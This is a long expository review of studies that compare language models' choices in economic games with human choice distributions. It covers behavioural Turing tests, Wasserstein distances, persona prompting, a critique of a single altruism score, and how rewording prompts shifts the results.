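A random sample of people will not exactly match the population it comes from. If a researcher drew 50 people at random from a large population with the shares in the table, the distance between their choices and the whole population's would average about $2.80. For 1,000 people, it would average about 60 cents. A model's distance from the human population is meaningful only when compared with the distance for a random human sample with the same number of choices.

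Huang and colleagues estimated the human-to-human distance for *BehaviorBench* by repeatedly resampling the human responses. For first-round choices in games, this Wasserstein distance was 2.0. The 20 models they tested had distances from the human responses of between 16.3 and 31.4, so chance differences between samples cannot explain the gap.

This reference point covers only sampling error within one dataset. A researcher with data from several laboratories can also calculate the distances between their datasets and use those as a more lenient standard.

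### The behavioural Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing whether an interrogator could tell a machine from a human. Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, applied this idea to economic games. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play each role in six games 30 times and compared the choices with records of 108,314 people, 88,595 of whom had played games on the teaching platform MobLab. The rest had answered a personality questionnaire.

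For each comparison, a program draws one of the chatbot's choices and one human choice at random. Whichever choice is more common among people wins, and equally common choices tie. If a chatbot gives $50, a person gives $37, and more people give $50 than $37, the chatbot wins. As a benchmark, the researchers also compared random people with each other, and each side won 39.5% of the time. GPT-4 passed the test, with 45.2% wins and 31.3% losses, while GPT-3.5 failed, with 30.0% wins and 45.3% losses.

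In the ultimatum game, GPT-4 offered exactly half every time, so its result does not mean that its choices were as varied as people's. Because half was also the most common human offer, GPT-4 won 66.1% of these comparisons, tied 33.9% and never lost, although about two-thirds of people had offered something else. The "always $50" model in the invented example would also never lose, and it would win 40% of its comparisons, while a random person from that population would win 24%.

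A chatbot that always makes the most common human choice never loses the test used by Mei and colleagues. They acknowledge that an interrogator who also knew the chatbot's habits would reach the opposite verdict. Such an interrogator would identify the chatbot every time, because it makes that choice more often than people do.

A chatbot could also lose these comparisons by being more generous than most people. GPT-4 cooperated in 91.7% of its first moves in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 45.1% for people. Because most people defected, GPT-4 won only 3.8% of the comparisons for this game and lost 50.3%.

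#### Five families of chatbots

In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with chatbots from five companies, collecting 50 valid answers per game from each. They also calculated Wasserstein distances.

| Chatbot | Won | Tied | Lost | Wasserstein distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 29.5% | 24.1% | 22.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 41.6% | 22.4% | 36.0% | 20.5 |
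| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 22.2% | 37.2% | 24.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.3% | 20.2% | 43.5% | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.9% | 17.2% | 52.9% | 22.2 |
| Random person | 39.5% | 21.0% | 39.5% | – |

*Average results of the behavioural Turing test and distances from the human distribution.*

The two measures rank the chatbots differently. Llama had the best record in the Turing test and Gemini the worst, but they were equally far from the human distribution. Gemini lost more than half of its comparisons, partly because it often offered $90 or more in the ultimatum game, which few people do. Xie and colleagues write that all five chatbots showed a remarkable ability to pass, which is too generous to Gemini.

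Of the 17 model versions in the study, an early GPT-3.5 came closest to the human distribution. The researchers attribute this to its relatively varied choices. GPT-3.5 had failed the original Turing test, so that test and the distance from the human distribution can lead to opposite conclusions about the same kind of model.

#### Current models

The pattern persists in models from late 2026. Saxena and colleagues tested eight language models on seven of the same game roles, along with ten *decision models*, which return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. The researchers sorted all numerical answers into ten equal ranges and used uniform choice, which picks every range equally often, as a baseline.

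| Model | Turing test win rate, compared with uniform choice | Wasserstein distance, compared with uniform choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | +26.6 | +16.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +27.0 | +10.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +23.3 | +14.7 |
| Perplexity's decision model | +4.3 | −2.4 |

*Differences in percentage points, calculated from the comparisons that Saxena and colleagues report. The distance is a percentage of the range of possible choices, and a positive difference means farther from people than uniform choice.*

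All the language models did much better than uniform random choice in the Turing test, and several did better than a randomly chosen person. But each model's choices were farther from the human distribution than uniform random choice was. The models concentrated their answers near the most common human choice, while people's choices in some of these games are spread almost evenly.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that the leading decision models capture the variation in human choices better than language models do. But in these games, even the best decision model was only 2.4 points closer to people's choices than a uniform spread over the options was. Most of its advantage over the language models came from spreading its answers more widely, which takes little knowledge of people.

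### Whose variation should a model match?

Most of the human distribution comes from asking many people once each, while the model's distribution comes from asking one model many times. Mei and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's variation may resemble that of one person answering the same question repeatedly. For example, someone who believes in equal splits might give away $50 of $100 all 30 times they are asked.

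*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) asks whom a model represents when its choices are compared with people's. A narrow distribution of choices is fine if the model stands for one person, but it is an error if each answer is supposed to be a random draw from the population. In the second case, the distribution's shape also matters. Human choices tend to have several peaks, which suggests different kinds of people, while the models' choices usually have one.

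Researchers who use models in place of human participants need the models' answers to vary as much as people's do, but they usually vary too little. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a study of operations-management experiments, separates the Wasserstein distance between model and human answers into a part due to the difference in averages and a part due to the difference in spread. In some experiments, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the distance. For the invented "always $30" model, it would account for the entire distance.

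Huang and colleagues found that more recent models also vary less than people do. They compared standard deviations across nine tasks, including surveys and games. The leading general-purpose models had 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the human averages but had the narrowest spread, at 53%. Centaur-70B, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, reached 93%.

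#### Predicting one person or a population

A model that matches the distribution of human choices can still be bad at predicting individuals. In the invented population, a program that randomly gives nothing 40% of the time and $50 the rest of the time matches the human shares exactly, but its prediction of what a particular person gives is wrong by $24 on average. The "always $50" model is wrong by only $20 on average. Without information about the person, the guess with the smallest average error is the median, and a model that always guesses the median has no spread.

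This may help explain why the two *BehaviorBench* rankings differ so much. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked third and fourth of the 20 models on individual predictions, but ninth and eleventh on distributions. Centaur ranked second on distributions and eighteenth on individual predictions. The distributional ranking is the relevant one for forecasting how a population will respond, and the individual ranking for forecasting a given person's choice.

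### Asking models to predict people

The tests so far mostly compare human choices with a model's own choices. Researchers can also ask a model to predict what people would do.

Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025), in *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict*, compared language models' predictions with the spread of human choices in the dictator game. Their benchmark contains the instructions from 106 experiments in 12 countries and the participants' choices. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing to predict those choices.

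Human choices in these experiments peak at keeping everything, splitting equally, and giving everything away. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o reproduced this pattern, but both predicted too little selfishness and too much altruism. The first version of the benchmark, from 2023, had 108 experiments, in which people gave 30.6% on average and GPT-4 predicted they would give 42.4%.

A prediction can therefore have all the right peaks but give them the wrong weights. Suppose 45% of people give nothing, 49% give half and 6% give everything, for an average of 30.5%. If a model predicts 25%, 65% and 10%, its average is 42.5%. The total variation is 0.2, and the Wasserstein distance is 12 points, the same as the difference between the averages. The Wasserstein distance equals that difference whenever all the probability that has to move goes in the same direction, as it does here but not with the "always $30"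 model.

Capraro and colleagues call the error an "optimistic bias". Someone who used these predictions to plan a charity appeal would probably overestimate how much people would give. The four chatbots date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the bias may differ in current models.

#### Expectations about trust

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured what share of the money 20 models predict the banker will return in a trust game. They call each model's predicted distribution over this share its *trustworthiness prior*.

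Yan and colleagues used a repeated procedure instead of a single question. They give the model the results of five earlier games, and it predicts what share the banker will return in a new one. If it predicts 0.4, a program simulates five new games in which the banker holds $3, $9, $15, $21 and $27 and returns each dollar with probability 0.4. The model then predicts again from these new results. Because five games contain only limited information, the influence of the starting value fades, and the predictions drift towards the model's prior expectation. They ran 270 such chains of 30 rounds for each model, with starting values from 0.1 to 0.9.

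The theory behind this method assumes that each answer is a random draw from the model's beliefs. If a model instead always reports its best estimate, its answers will be less spread out than its beliefs.

The human data come from Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis of trust games, in which people returned 37.2% on average, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points. GPT-4.1's predictions were closest to this distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.130. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns than the human average. The predictions of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B had two peaks, which suggests that each model switched between two predictions.

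The match between GPT-4.1 and people is weaker evidence than it looks. Because the baseline is a meta-analysis, its standard deviation most likely describes how much the averages of experiments differ. Individual bankers vary more than that, since some return nothing and others return half or more. A model that matched this baseline perfectly could still vary less than people do. Yan and colleagues also calculated the KL divergence with the model first, which gives only a small penalty for missing part of the human distribution. The "always $50" model, for example, had a divergence of only 0.74 bits.

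The researchers also checked whether the expectations fit GPT-4.1's own behaviour as a banker. Predictions based on its elicited prior had a typical error of 0.119, compared with 0.161 for a prior that treats all shares as equally likely. The elicited prior was therefore useful, but barely more so than the human averages, which gave a typical error of 0.127.

### Giving agents human traits

If one prompt produces too narrow a range of answers, researchers can try many prompts that describe different people. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* did this with data from a paid survey of 1,000 Americans, which measured 21 behavioural traits, including altruism, reciprocity and dislike of having less than others. Each of 1,000 simulated players received one respondent's traits, age, gender and country in its prompt and played the ultimatum game with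 100 coins.

Without these personas, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted almost any offer above 20 coins. With them, acceptance rose more gradually with the size of the offer, as it does among people. The personas reduced the Wasserstein distance between GPT-4o's choices and the human data by 69% when it was the responder, but by only 18% when it was the proposer. The researchers suggest that proposers are harder to imitate because they must anticipate the responder's reaction, whereas a responder's choice depends more directly on traits such as dislike of inequality.

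Adding detail to the persona did not always bring a model's choices closer to people's. Gemini's responder choices were closest with a persona of six traits. With all 21 traits, their distance from human choices was about twice as large, though still smaller than with no persona.

The published distances are hard to interpret as amounts of money. Without a persona, Gemini almost always offered 40 coins, so its distance should equal the average gap between human offers and 40. The reported distance is 0.0149, or about 1.5 coins if it is a share of the pot. But the paper also states that people tend to offer close to 50, which would make the gap several times larger. The changes in the models' offers and acceptances are therefore better evidence than the size of the distances.

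The people who supplied the traits were not the people who played the ultimatum game, so the study cannot show whether an agent behaves like its own human counterpart. The researchers also set the temperature to zero. Without personas, each model received the same prompt 1,000 times, so its offers could hardly vary. Any variation in the prompts might have widened the distribution, even if the traits were irrelevant.

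In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, a study of ten game roles, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 short profiles such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5" and looked for the mixture of profiles that came closest to the choices of 78,657 people. Without a profile, the model's choices usually fell on one or two points. With mixtures of three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust), its distribution largely overlapped with the human one in most roles. When the researchers chose the best traits for each role separately, two traits were often enough to match the human distribution as closely as a random sample of 1,000 people would.

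This close fit comes partly from the method, because the researchers chose the weights in each mixture to match the human data. Three traits with five levels each allow 125 profiles. The result shows that GPT-4.1 can produce nearly the full range of human choices when the prompt varies, but it doesn't show that the model can estimate how common each choice is.

A harder test is to predict choices in a game that wasn't used to fit the profile. Jackson and colleagues took people who had played at least five roles, found the profile that best matched each person's choices in all but one role, and used it to predict the remaining choice. The average error was 11% higher than that of a machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in the same game. Using a randomly chosen person's choice as the prediction was 43% worse than that model. The profiles therefore carry some information about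 individuals, although the 11% figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers used whichever number of traits worked best in each game.

They also tried irrelevant traits, such as a preference for the colour orange and the amount of milk in coffee. Adding just one still improved the match to individual people considerably, because changing its level changed the model's choices and gave the matching procedure more options. Adding more helped much less, and the economic traits fitted better overall. The study of bias-adjusted agents had no such control, so some of its improvement may come from varying the prompt rather than from the human traits. A better control would replace those traits with irrelevant ones that vary just as much. Shuffling the traits among the agents would not settle the question, because the same set of prompts would produce the same distribution.

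## A single altruism score followed from test to human comparison

Persico, Baggot and Di Piero (2025) propose describing a model's behaviour by a single position on a scale from selfish to altruistic. Their paper, *AI and Ethical Decisions*, comes from Communitas 2025, a conference at the Pontifical University of Saint Thomas Aquinas in Rome. They gave eight models and a group of conference participants the same multiple-choice test, based on the dictator and ultimatum games. They scored the answers with one parameter, *p*, and measured how far each model's results were from the participants'.

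The paper concludes that Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o came closest to human behaviour, and links this to the two models' reasoning ability. The test is cheap and easy to repeat, but its scoring does not support that conclusion.

### From four motives to one parameter

The method starts from a utility function with four motives: self-interest, concern for the total payoff, inequality aversion and altruism. Each motive has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In its simplest form, such a function is

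utility = *w*₁ × own payoff + *w*₂ × total payoff − *w*₃ × gap + *w*₄ × other's payoff

Persico and colleagues tie all the weights to *p*, which runs from 0 to 1, instead of estimating each one separately. They arrange the motives along this scale in the order above and centre a bell-shaped curve on each. A motive's weight is the height of its curve at *p*, divided by the combined height of all four curves there. As *p* rises, the weight moves from self-interest to the total payoff, then to inequality aversion and finally to altruism.

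Suppose the curves are centred at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. At *p* = 0.5, the total payoff and inequality aversion each have a weight of 0.47, and self-interest and altruism each have a weight of 0.03.

With the weights fixed, a researcher can calculate the best answer to every question. Persico and colleagues did this for many values of *p* and put the expected answers in a table. They then looked for the value of *p* whose expected answers matched the most of a model's actual answers, and accepted it only if at least two thirds matched.

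### A small test with three questions

An invented test shows how much this procedure can leave open. It uses the weights from the example above.

| Question | Option A | Option B | Expected answer changes from A to B at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 and $2 | $6 and $8 | *p* = 0.22 |
| 2 | $10 and $5 | $6 and $6 | *p* = 0.45 |
| 3 | $7 and $6 | $3 and $10 | *p* = 0.88 |

*The chooser gets the first amount and the other player the second.*

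At *p* = 0.5, option A in question 2 is worth 0.03 × 10 + 0.47 × 15 − 0.47 × 5 + 0.03 × 5 = 5.15. Option B is worth 0.03 × 6 + 0.47 × 12 + 0.03 × 6 = 6.00, so the expected answer is B. Repeating this for the other questions, and for *p* in steps of 0.1, gives the complete table.

| Value of *p* | Expected answers |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | AAA |
| 0.3, 0.4 | BAA |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | BBA |
| 0.9, 1 | BBB |

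If a model answers BBA, every altruism score from 0.45 to 0.88 fits its answers perfectly. Extra questions narrow this range only if their expected answers change somewhere inside it.

A different problem arises when no value of *p* matches every answer, because the average of the best values can fit worse than any of them. For example, the answers BAB agree with both BAA and BBB on two questions out of three, so they pass the two-thirds rule. The best values of *p* are 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1, which average 0.65, but at 0.65 only one answer in three matches.

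All eight possible sets of answers pass the rule in this small test. The rule is stricter when there are more questions and options. With six questions, someone answering at random would match a given row of the table on at least four of them about 4% of the time if each question had four options, and 34% of the time if each had two.

### The results

Persico and colleagues turned the matching values into a curve using *kernel density estimation*, which places a small bell curve over each value and adds the bell curves together. The resulting curve peaks at the model's best-fitting *p*. For the human curve, they estimated *p* for each participant and smoothed the averages of those estimates. Of the 44 people who took the test, 39 filled in the answer sheet correctly.

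The last step is to compute the L1 distance, which here is the area between a model's curve and the human curve. Its maximum is 2, reached when the curves do not overlap.

| Chooser | Peak of the curve | L1 distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.644 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.44 to 0.49 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Copilot, quick mode | 0.44 to 0.49 | 0.71 |
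| Gemma 3 | 0.44 to 0.49 | 0.80 |
| o4-mini | 0.28 | 1.24 |
| Copilot, thinking mode | 0.28 | 1.24 |

*Results from Persico and colleagues, who give a shared range for three of the peaks.*

The last two rows have the same peak and, to four decimal places, the same distance. The two systems probably gave the same answers, or at least answers that fit the same values of *p*.

### Why the closer peak has the larger distance

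Llama's peak is closer to the human peak than GPT-4o's is (0.07 away versus 0.11), but GPT-4o has the smaller L1 distance. This can happen because L1 distance also depends on the width and shape of the curves.

Suppose the human curve is flat from 0.4 to 0.9. If one model's curve is flat from 0.6 to 0.7, it has the same centre as the human curve but shares only a fifth of its area, and its distance from the human curve is 1.6. If another model's curve is flat from 0.3 to 0.8, its centre is 0.1 too low, but it shares four fifths of its area with the human curve and its distance is 0.4. The actual curves fit this pattern, since Llama's was relatively narrow and GPT-4o's was wider, with a hint of two peaks.

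The human curve is wide mainly because people differ from each other, whereas a model's curve is wide when many values of *p* fit its answers, which means the test has not measured its preferences precisely. A model can therefore move closer to the human curve just because the test measured its preferences less precisely.

Eight participants gave the most common set of human answers, which corresponds to *p* = 0.725. A model that gave the same answers would agree with more people than a model that gave any other set. But if few other values of *p* fitted those answers, the model's curve would be narrow and its distance from people would be large.

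Persico and colleagues take the narrower curves of the Meta and Google models as a sign that changes in context affect them less. But they gave each model one consistent set of prompts and repeated the test only twice. A narrow curve therefore shows that few values of *p* fit the answers, but it doesn't show whether the answers would stay the same if the prompts were worded differently.

The distances also depend on how much the researcher smooths the curves. Wider bells blur the differences between any two curves, so they can reduce the distance between a model and people but never increase it. A distance of 0.45 is hard to interpret without a reference point calculated in the same way. The gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Llama is too small to rank them.

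### The people at the conference

The human test closely matched the models' test. Participants had the same instructions as the models and wrote their answers in the same format. They took the test before any discussion of the models' results or the theory behind it.

The sample is the weak point. The participants had chosen to attend a conference whose theme was "Artificial Intelligence and the Common Good", according to Oikonomia, the journal that published the paper. People interested in the common good may well be more generous than average, or want to look it when they hand their answers to a researcher, so the peak of 0.644 is best read as describing only this group.

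People varied a great deal even within the group. Eight participants gave the most common set of answers, two gave the second most common, and every other set came from one person, so 39 people produced 31 different sets. The eight make up 21% of the sample, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 33%.

Published meta-analyses offer a broader human baseline. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with figures from such meta-analyses. None matched people's giving in the dictator game, and only one matched their average ultimatum offer of 40%. The tests are too different to say that this result contradicts the close matches in Rome, but it is a reason not to generalise from those matches. Adding a few standard dictator game questions to the Communitas test would allow a direct comparison with published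 data.

### The order of the motives

The scale from 0 to 1 makes sense only if the four motives can be ordered along a single dimension. Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv estimated the preferences of individual Americans and separated them into two trade-offs, one between a person's own payoff and other people's, and one between equality and the total payoff. About as many people leaned towards equality as towards the total payoff.

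Someone who cares about the total gets a lower *p* score than someone who cares about equality, and so looks more selfish. But the two may be willing to give up the same amount for others and differ only in whether they mind an unequal result.

Some consistent choosers don't fit anywhere on the scale. For example, a chooser might put half the weight on the total payoff, half on altruism and none on inequality. In question 2 of the invented test, this chooser values A ($10 and $5) at 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 5 = 10 and B ($6 and $6) at 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 6 = 9, and so picks A. The chooser picks B on the other two questions. No value of *p* predicts this pattern, BAB, because inequality aversion lies between the total payoff and altruism on the scale, and no value of *p* combines those two without it. The averaging method would place this chooser at 0.65, next to inequality aversion, even though the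 chooser gives inequality no weight.

The four motives also leave out fear of rejection, so the score counts a cautious ultimatum offer as concern for others.

### The claim about reasoning models

Persico and colleagues conclude that reasoning models behave less selfishly than other models. They count only Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o as clear reasoning models and class DeepSeek-R1 as a non-reasoning one. This is close to the opposite of normal usage, in which a reasoning model is one trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

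*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the model of that name, describes training it to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI (2025) reports in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that it also trained both models with reinforcement learning on chains of thought. Copilot's thinking mode is presumably Think Deeper, which ran on OpenAI's reasoning model o1, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Free, Unlimited Access to Think Deeper and Voice*.

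With the usual classification, the result reverses. The three reasoning systems (o4-mini, Copilot's thinking mode and DeepSeek-R1) have peaks averaging about 0.34, and the other five average about 0.53. The paper also names GPT-4o mini as an example of a self-interested model, although its peak was 0.48. This may be a mix-up with o4-mini, whose peak was 0.28.

Eight models are too few to settle the question, but a better-controlled study points in the same direction as the corrected result. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same four companies, with 100 trials per model in each game.

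| Non-reasoning model | Share given | Reasoning counterpart | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | o1 | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% | DeepSeek-R1 | 27.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32.1% |

*Average dictator gifts reported by Li and Shirado.*

They also kept the model the same and changed only the amount of reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of one-shot public goods games when it answered directly, and in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found a similar difference in public goods games where players could join a group that punishes free-riders. Reasoning models free-rode far more often than traditional models, which hardly ever did.

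Reasoning does not make every model selfish. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 96 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas even with extended thinking. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), reasoning models cooperated every time in a game where cooperation was also best for themselves, while non-reasoning models did not. Non-reasoning models may therefore be generous partly because they understand the payoffs less well, and a lower *p* may partly show that a model has calculated them correctly.

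### One number or several?

A single score is easy for a regulator or buyer to read and for developers to track from one model to the next. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, want to use preferences estimated from economic games for disclosure, certification and insurance, because outsiders could understand and replicate the measurements. Their argument supports game-based measures in general, so it applies equally to a short profile of several numbers.

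The best evidence for a single number comes from a much broader test. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, such as honesty and resistance to manipulation, in 904 scenarios. The weighted combination of scores that captured the most variation between models accounted for 60.2% of it, and the next combination for only 7.8%. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others, except self-preservation.

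An average of those scores is therefore informative, though Petrova and Burden acknowledge that 24 models are few for 37 behaviours and that the pattern could arise because developers train for all the behaviours at once. The common factor also correlated at 0.72 with a general index of capability, so it partly measures how capable a model is.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found less support for a single score on a narrower trait, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. They analysed how 81 AI models responded to 398 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark to test whether one such tendency could explain the responses. They hid a fifth of the responses and tried to predict them from the rest. The best statistical model with one underlying trait had a prediction error of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a model with separate traits for direct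 requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text. Two AI models with the same overall score can therefore differ in which requests they refuse.

The two findings are compatible. Many behaviours can rise and fall together closely enough for a rough ranking, even if their total hides differences that matter for a particular use. Both studies tested whether the scores fitted one dimension, but Persico and colleagues built that dimension into their scoring, so their results cannot show whether it exists.

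There is little evidence that altruism in particular is a single dimension. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, gave 24 models a forced-choice task, a self-rating questionnaire and a word-association task. The correlations between the three measures were only 0.22 to 0.36, and none was statistically significant, though with so few models the true correlations could still be moderate. A pilot version of the forced-choice task included a balanced option between the selfish and the generous one, and every model chose it every time. Without that option, the share of generous choices ranged from 48% to 85%, so a single answer option can change how much models appear to differ.

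A high *p* also does not indicate good behaviour more broadly. Llama 3.3 had the highest peak of the eight models in Rome, but Petrova and Burden ranked its 70-billion-parameter version 21st of 24 for alignment, well below GPT-4o in 12th. The order may not hold even in choices about money. An updated version of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) describes the earlier Llama-3-70B as more selfish than GPT-4o. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) treats its own scores as resemblance to one human sample on one instrument, not as proof of moral superiority or a sufficient basis for deployment, and the same caution suits all such comparisons.

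### A better score from the same test

The Communitas test is worth keeping. Each chooser answers with one line of letters, so the test works on any chatbot and costs almost nothing to run. It combines several trade-offs instead of using a single gift, and people and models can take it in the same form. Most of the problems come from the scoring, which researchers could change without making the test much longer.

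The simplest change is to publish the answers and the full range of *p* that fits them. In the invented test, a model that answers BBA would get a range of 0.45 to 0.88 instead of a peak somewhere in the middle. Researchers could then add questions whose expected answers change at values of *p* inside the widest ranges.

A larger improvement would be to report two numbers, one for the weight on the other player's payoff and one for the weight on equality. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* uses a similar formula. Its altruism parameter, between 0 and 1, divides the weight on money between the two players, and a separate parameter accounts for the gap between their payoffs. Persico and colleagues also suggest extending their method to more than one parameter. Researchers could test whether the second number improves predictions by leaving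 out one question at a time and seeing which version better predicts the missing answer.

Questions in which the chooser divides money between two other people would also help, because they remove self-interest. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) uses this *spectator* design with MBA students. It notes that 78% of the law students in an earlier dictator-game study put their own income first, so their apparent preference for efficiency was partly self-interest.

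The comparison needs to treat people and models the same way. Persico and colleagues considered scoring each participant as if they were a model, but judged it less efficient for benchmarking. Scoring participants individually would take only 39 more calculations and would show how far a typical participant is from the group. If most participants were as far from the human curve as o4-mini is, the model's distance of 1.24 would not be evidence of unusual behaviour.

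## How prompts, settings and data handling change the score

A score is *reliable* if the same model gets about the same result when irrelevant details of the question change, such as the name of the currency or the order of the options. Reliability doesn't cover differences between tasks, such as the very different offers Cook and colleagues got from the same models as advisers and as players, or differences between models, such as the swings in cooperation between generations. Even when a model's answers are stable, the program that records them and the researcher who analyses them can introduce errors.

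### Rewording the dictator game

*Benevolent Dictators?* describes a test of this kind on eight models from eight companies, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers wrote ten neutral versions of an instruction to divide $10 with another participant and ran each one ten times at a temperature of 1, for up to 100 answers per condition. Then they changed the system prompt, the amount or the unit, one at a time, with eight variants of each. One system prompt was empty, three were very short, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four were long prompts taken from the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini chatbots.

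Most models usually split the money equally, whatever the variant. The short system prompts had little effect on any model except Mixtral. DeepSeek's long prompt made several models markedly more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, and so did Grok's. Claude's long prompt had no significant effect on any model.

Gemini was among the least stable models. It gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although these are two names for the same currency. This is clearer evidence of unreliability than a change between other units in the test, such as litres of water and kilograms of rice, which could give a chooser a real reason to divide differently. Gemini also gave away a larger share of larger sums, while people give a slightly smaller share.

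The paper shows these effects in plots without giving the averages, so their size is hard to state. It is also inconsistent about two models. It lists Llama and DeepSeek among those that became more generous under a long system prompt, but says elsewhere that system prompts barely affected Llama and that DeepSeek was stable in every setting.

The scoring adds another uncertainty, because each model converted its own free-text answer into two amounts, one kept and one given, and may have mixed them up. Using the same judge to convert all eight models' answers, and checking some of the conversions by hand, would separate conversion errors from differences in how much the models gave.

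### Random personas and framings

Ma (2026), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, varied many details at once. Every trial gave the model a random persona with nine demographic details, such as age, income and occupation, and one of 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Ma also randomized the temperature, the stakes and the recipient, who was a friend, a stranger, or a stranger the dictator would meet afterwards. In half of the game versions, the dictator could take money as well as give it. The main comparison covers ten models: GPT-4o and open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3 families.

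Ma used a regression for each model to estimate how each detail changed the share given. No people played these games, so Ma compared the direction of each effect with the direction found in earlier human studies. Llama 3.1 405B matched the human direction on 10 of 14 factors and GPT-4o on only two. When the models predicted what the described person would do, instead of playing as that person, Llama again matched on 10 and GPT-4o on four.

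Some effects were similar in most models. Eight of the ten gave more to a stranger they would meet afterwards, and most gave less when they could also take from the stranger. Other effects differed in direction between model families. A higher household income in the persona raised giving in the Gemma and Llama models but lowered it in the Phi and Qwen models. A higher temperature raised giving in the Llama models and lowered it in GPT-4o.

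Matching the direction of a human effect is a loose standard. If people give friends 10 percentage points more than strangers, a model matches them whether it gives friends 1 point more or 60. The number of matches also depends on the number of trials, because the same effect can be statistically significant in a large sample but not in a small one.

Ma kept only trials in which the model correctly calculated both players' final payoffs, which was 96% of trials for Llama 3.1 70B and 5% for Qwen 2.5 7B. This rule removes confused answers, but it can also distort the average, because the payoffs are easiest to calculate when no money changes hands. If a model is bad at arithmetic, the rule may keep most of its selfish trials and discard most of its generous ones.

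GPT-4o rarely follows human patterns, which is not necessarily a fault. Personality type made no significant difference to how much it gave, and Ma suggests that training against stereotypes may explain why it differs from people. A model that gives the same amount whatever the persona's sex or income simulates people poorly, but its score is more reliable because it doesn't vary with those details.

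### Sadness and reasoning

A test can also change a model's apparent mood. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) had models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families divide sums of $5 to $15 in a dictator game, with and without induced sadness. Human studies have found that sad people make more generous splits. The researchers induced sadness either with a prompt that told the model to feel sad or by adding a pattern associated with sadness to the model's internal activity, much as Cook and colleagues did with their control vectors.

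Both methods raised giving in all the reasoning models, but their effects were weaker and less consistent in the non-reasoning models. Reasoning therefore doesn't prevent mood from changing a model's score. The results don't show whether reasoning models give more or less than others overall, because each comparison is between a sad and a neutral version of the same model. The same reasoning models were better at following basic rules of rational choice, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C.

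Prompting a model with an emotion may work much like giving it an instruction. Tak and colleagues found that models often reasoned about the emotion they had been given and then drew a conclusion from it, so a model could be applying what it has read about sad people. In another task, prompting even mild fear made a small Qwen3 model turn down almost every gamble, a far more extreme response than humans show. Changing the model's internal activity had more moderate but less reliable effects. The mood of the preceding text can affect the results, so researchers should start each game in a new conversation unless they want to study that influence.

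### Assigned selfishness and generosity

The most direct way to change a score is to tell the model what kind of person to act as, as Phelps and Russell did with GPT-3.5 in 2023.

| Persona | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Control | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

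*Averages reported by Phelps and Russell for three versions of GPT-3.5.*

The personas had the expected effect, especially in the dictator game. Every persona was instructed that the object was to earn money for itself, so the control figure of 18% is not a neutral default.

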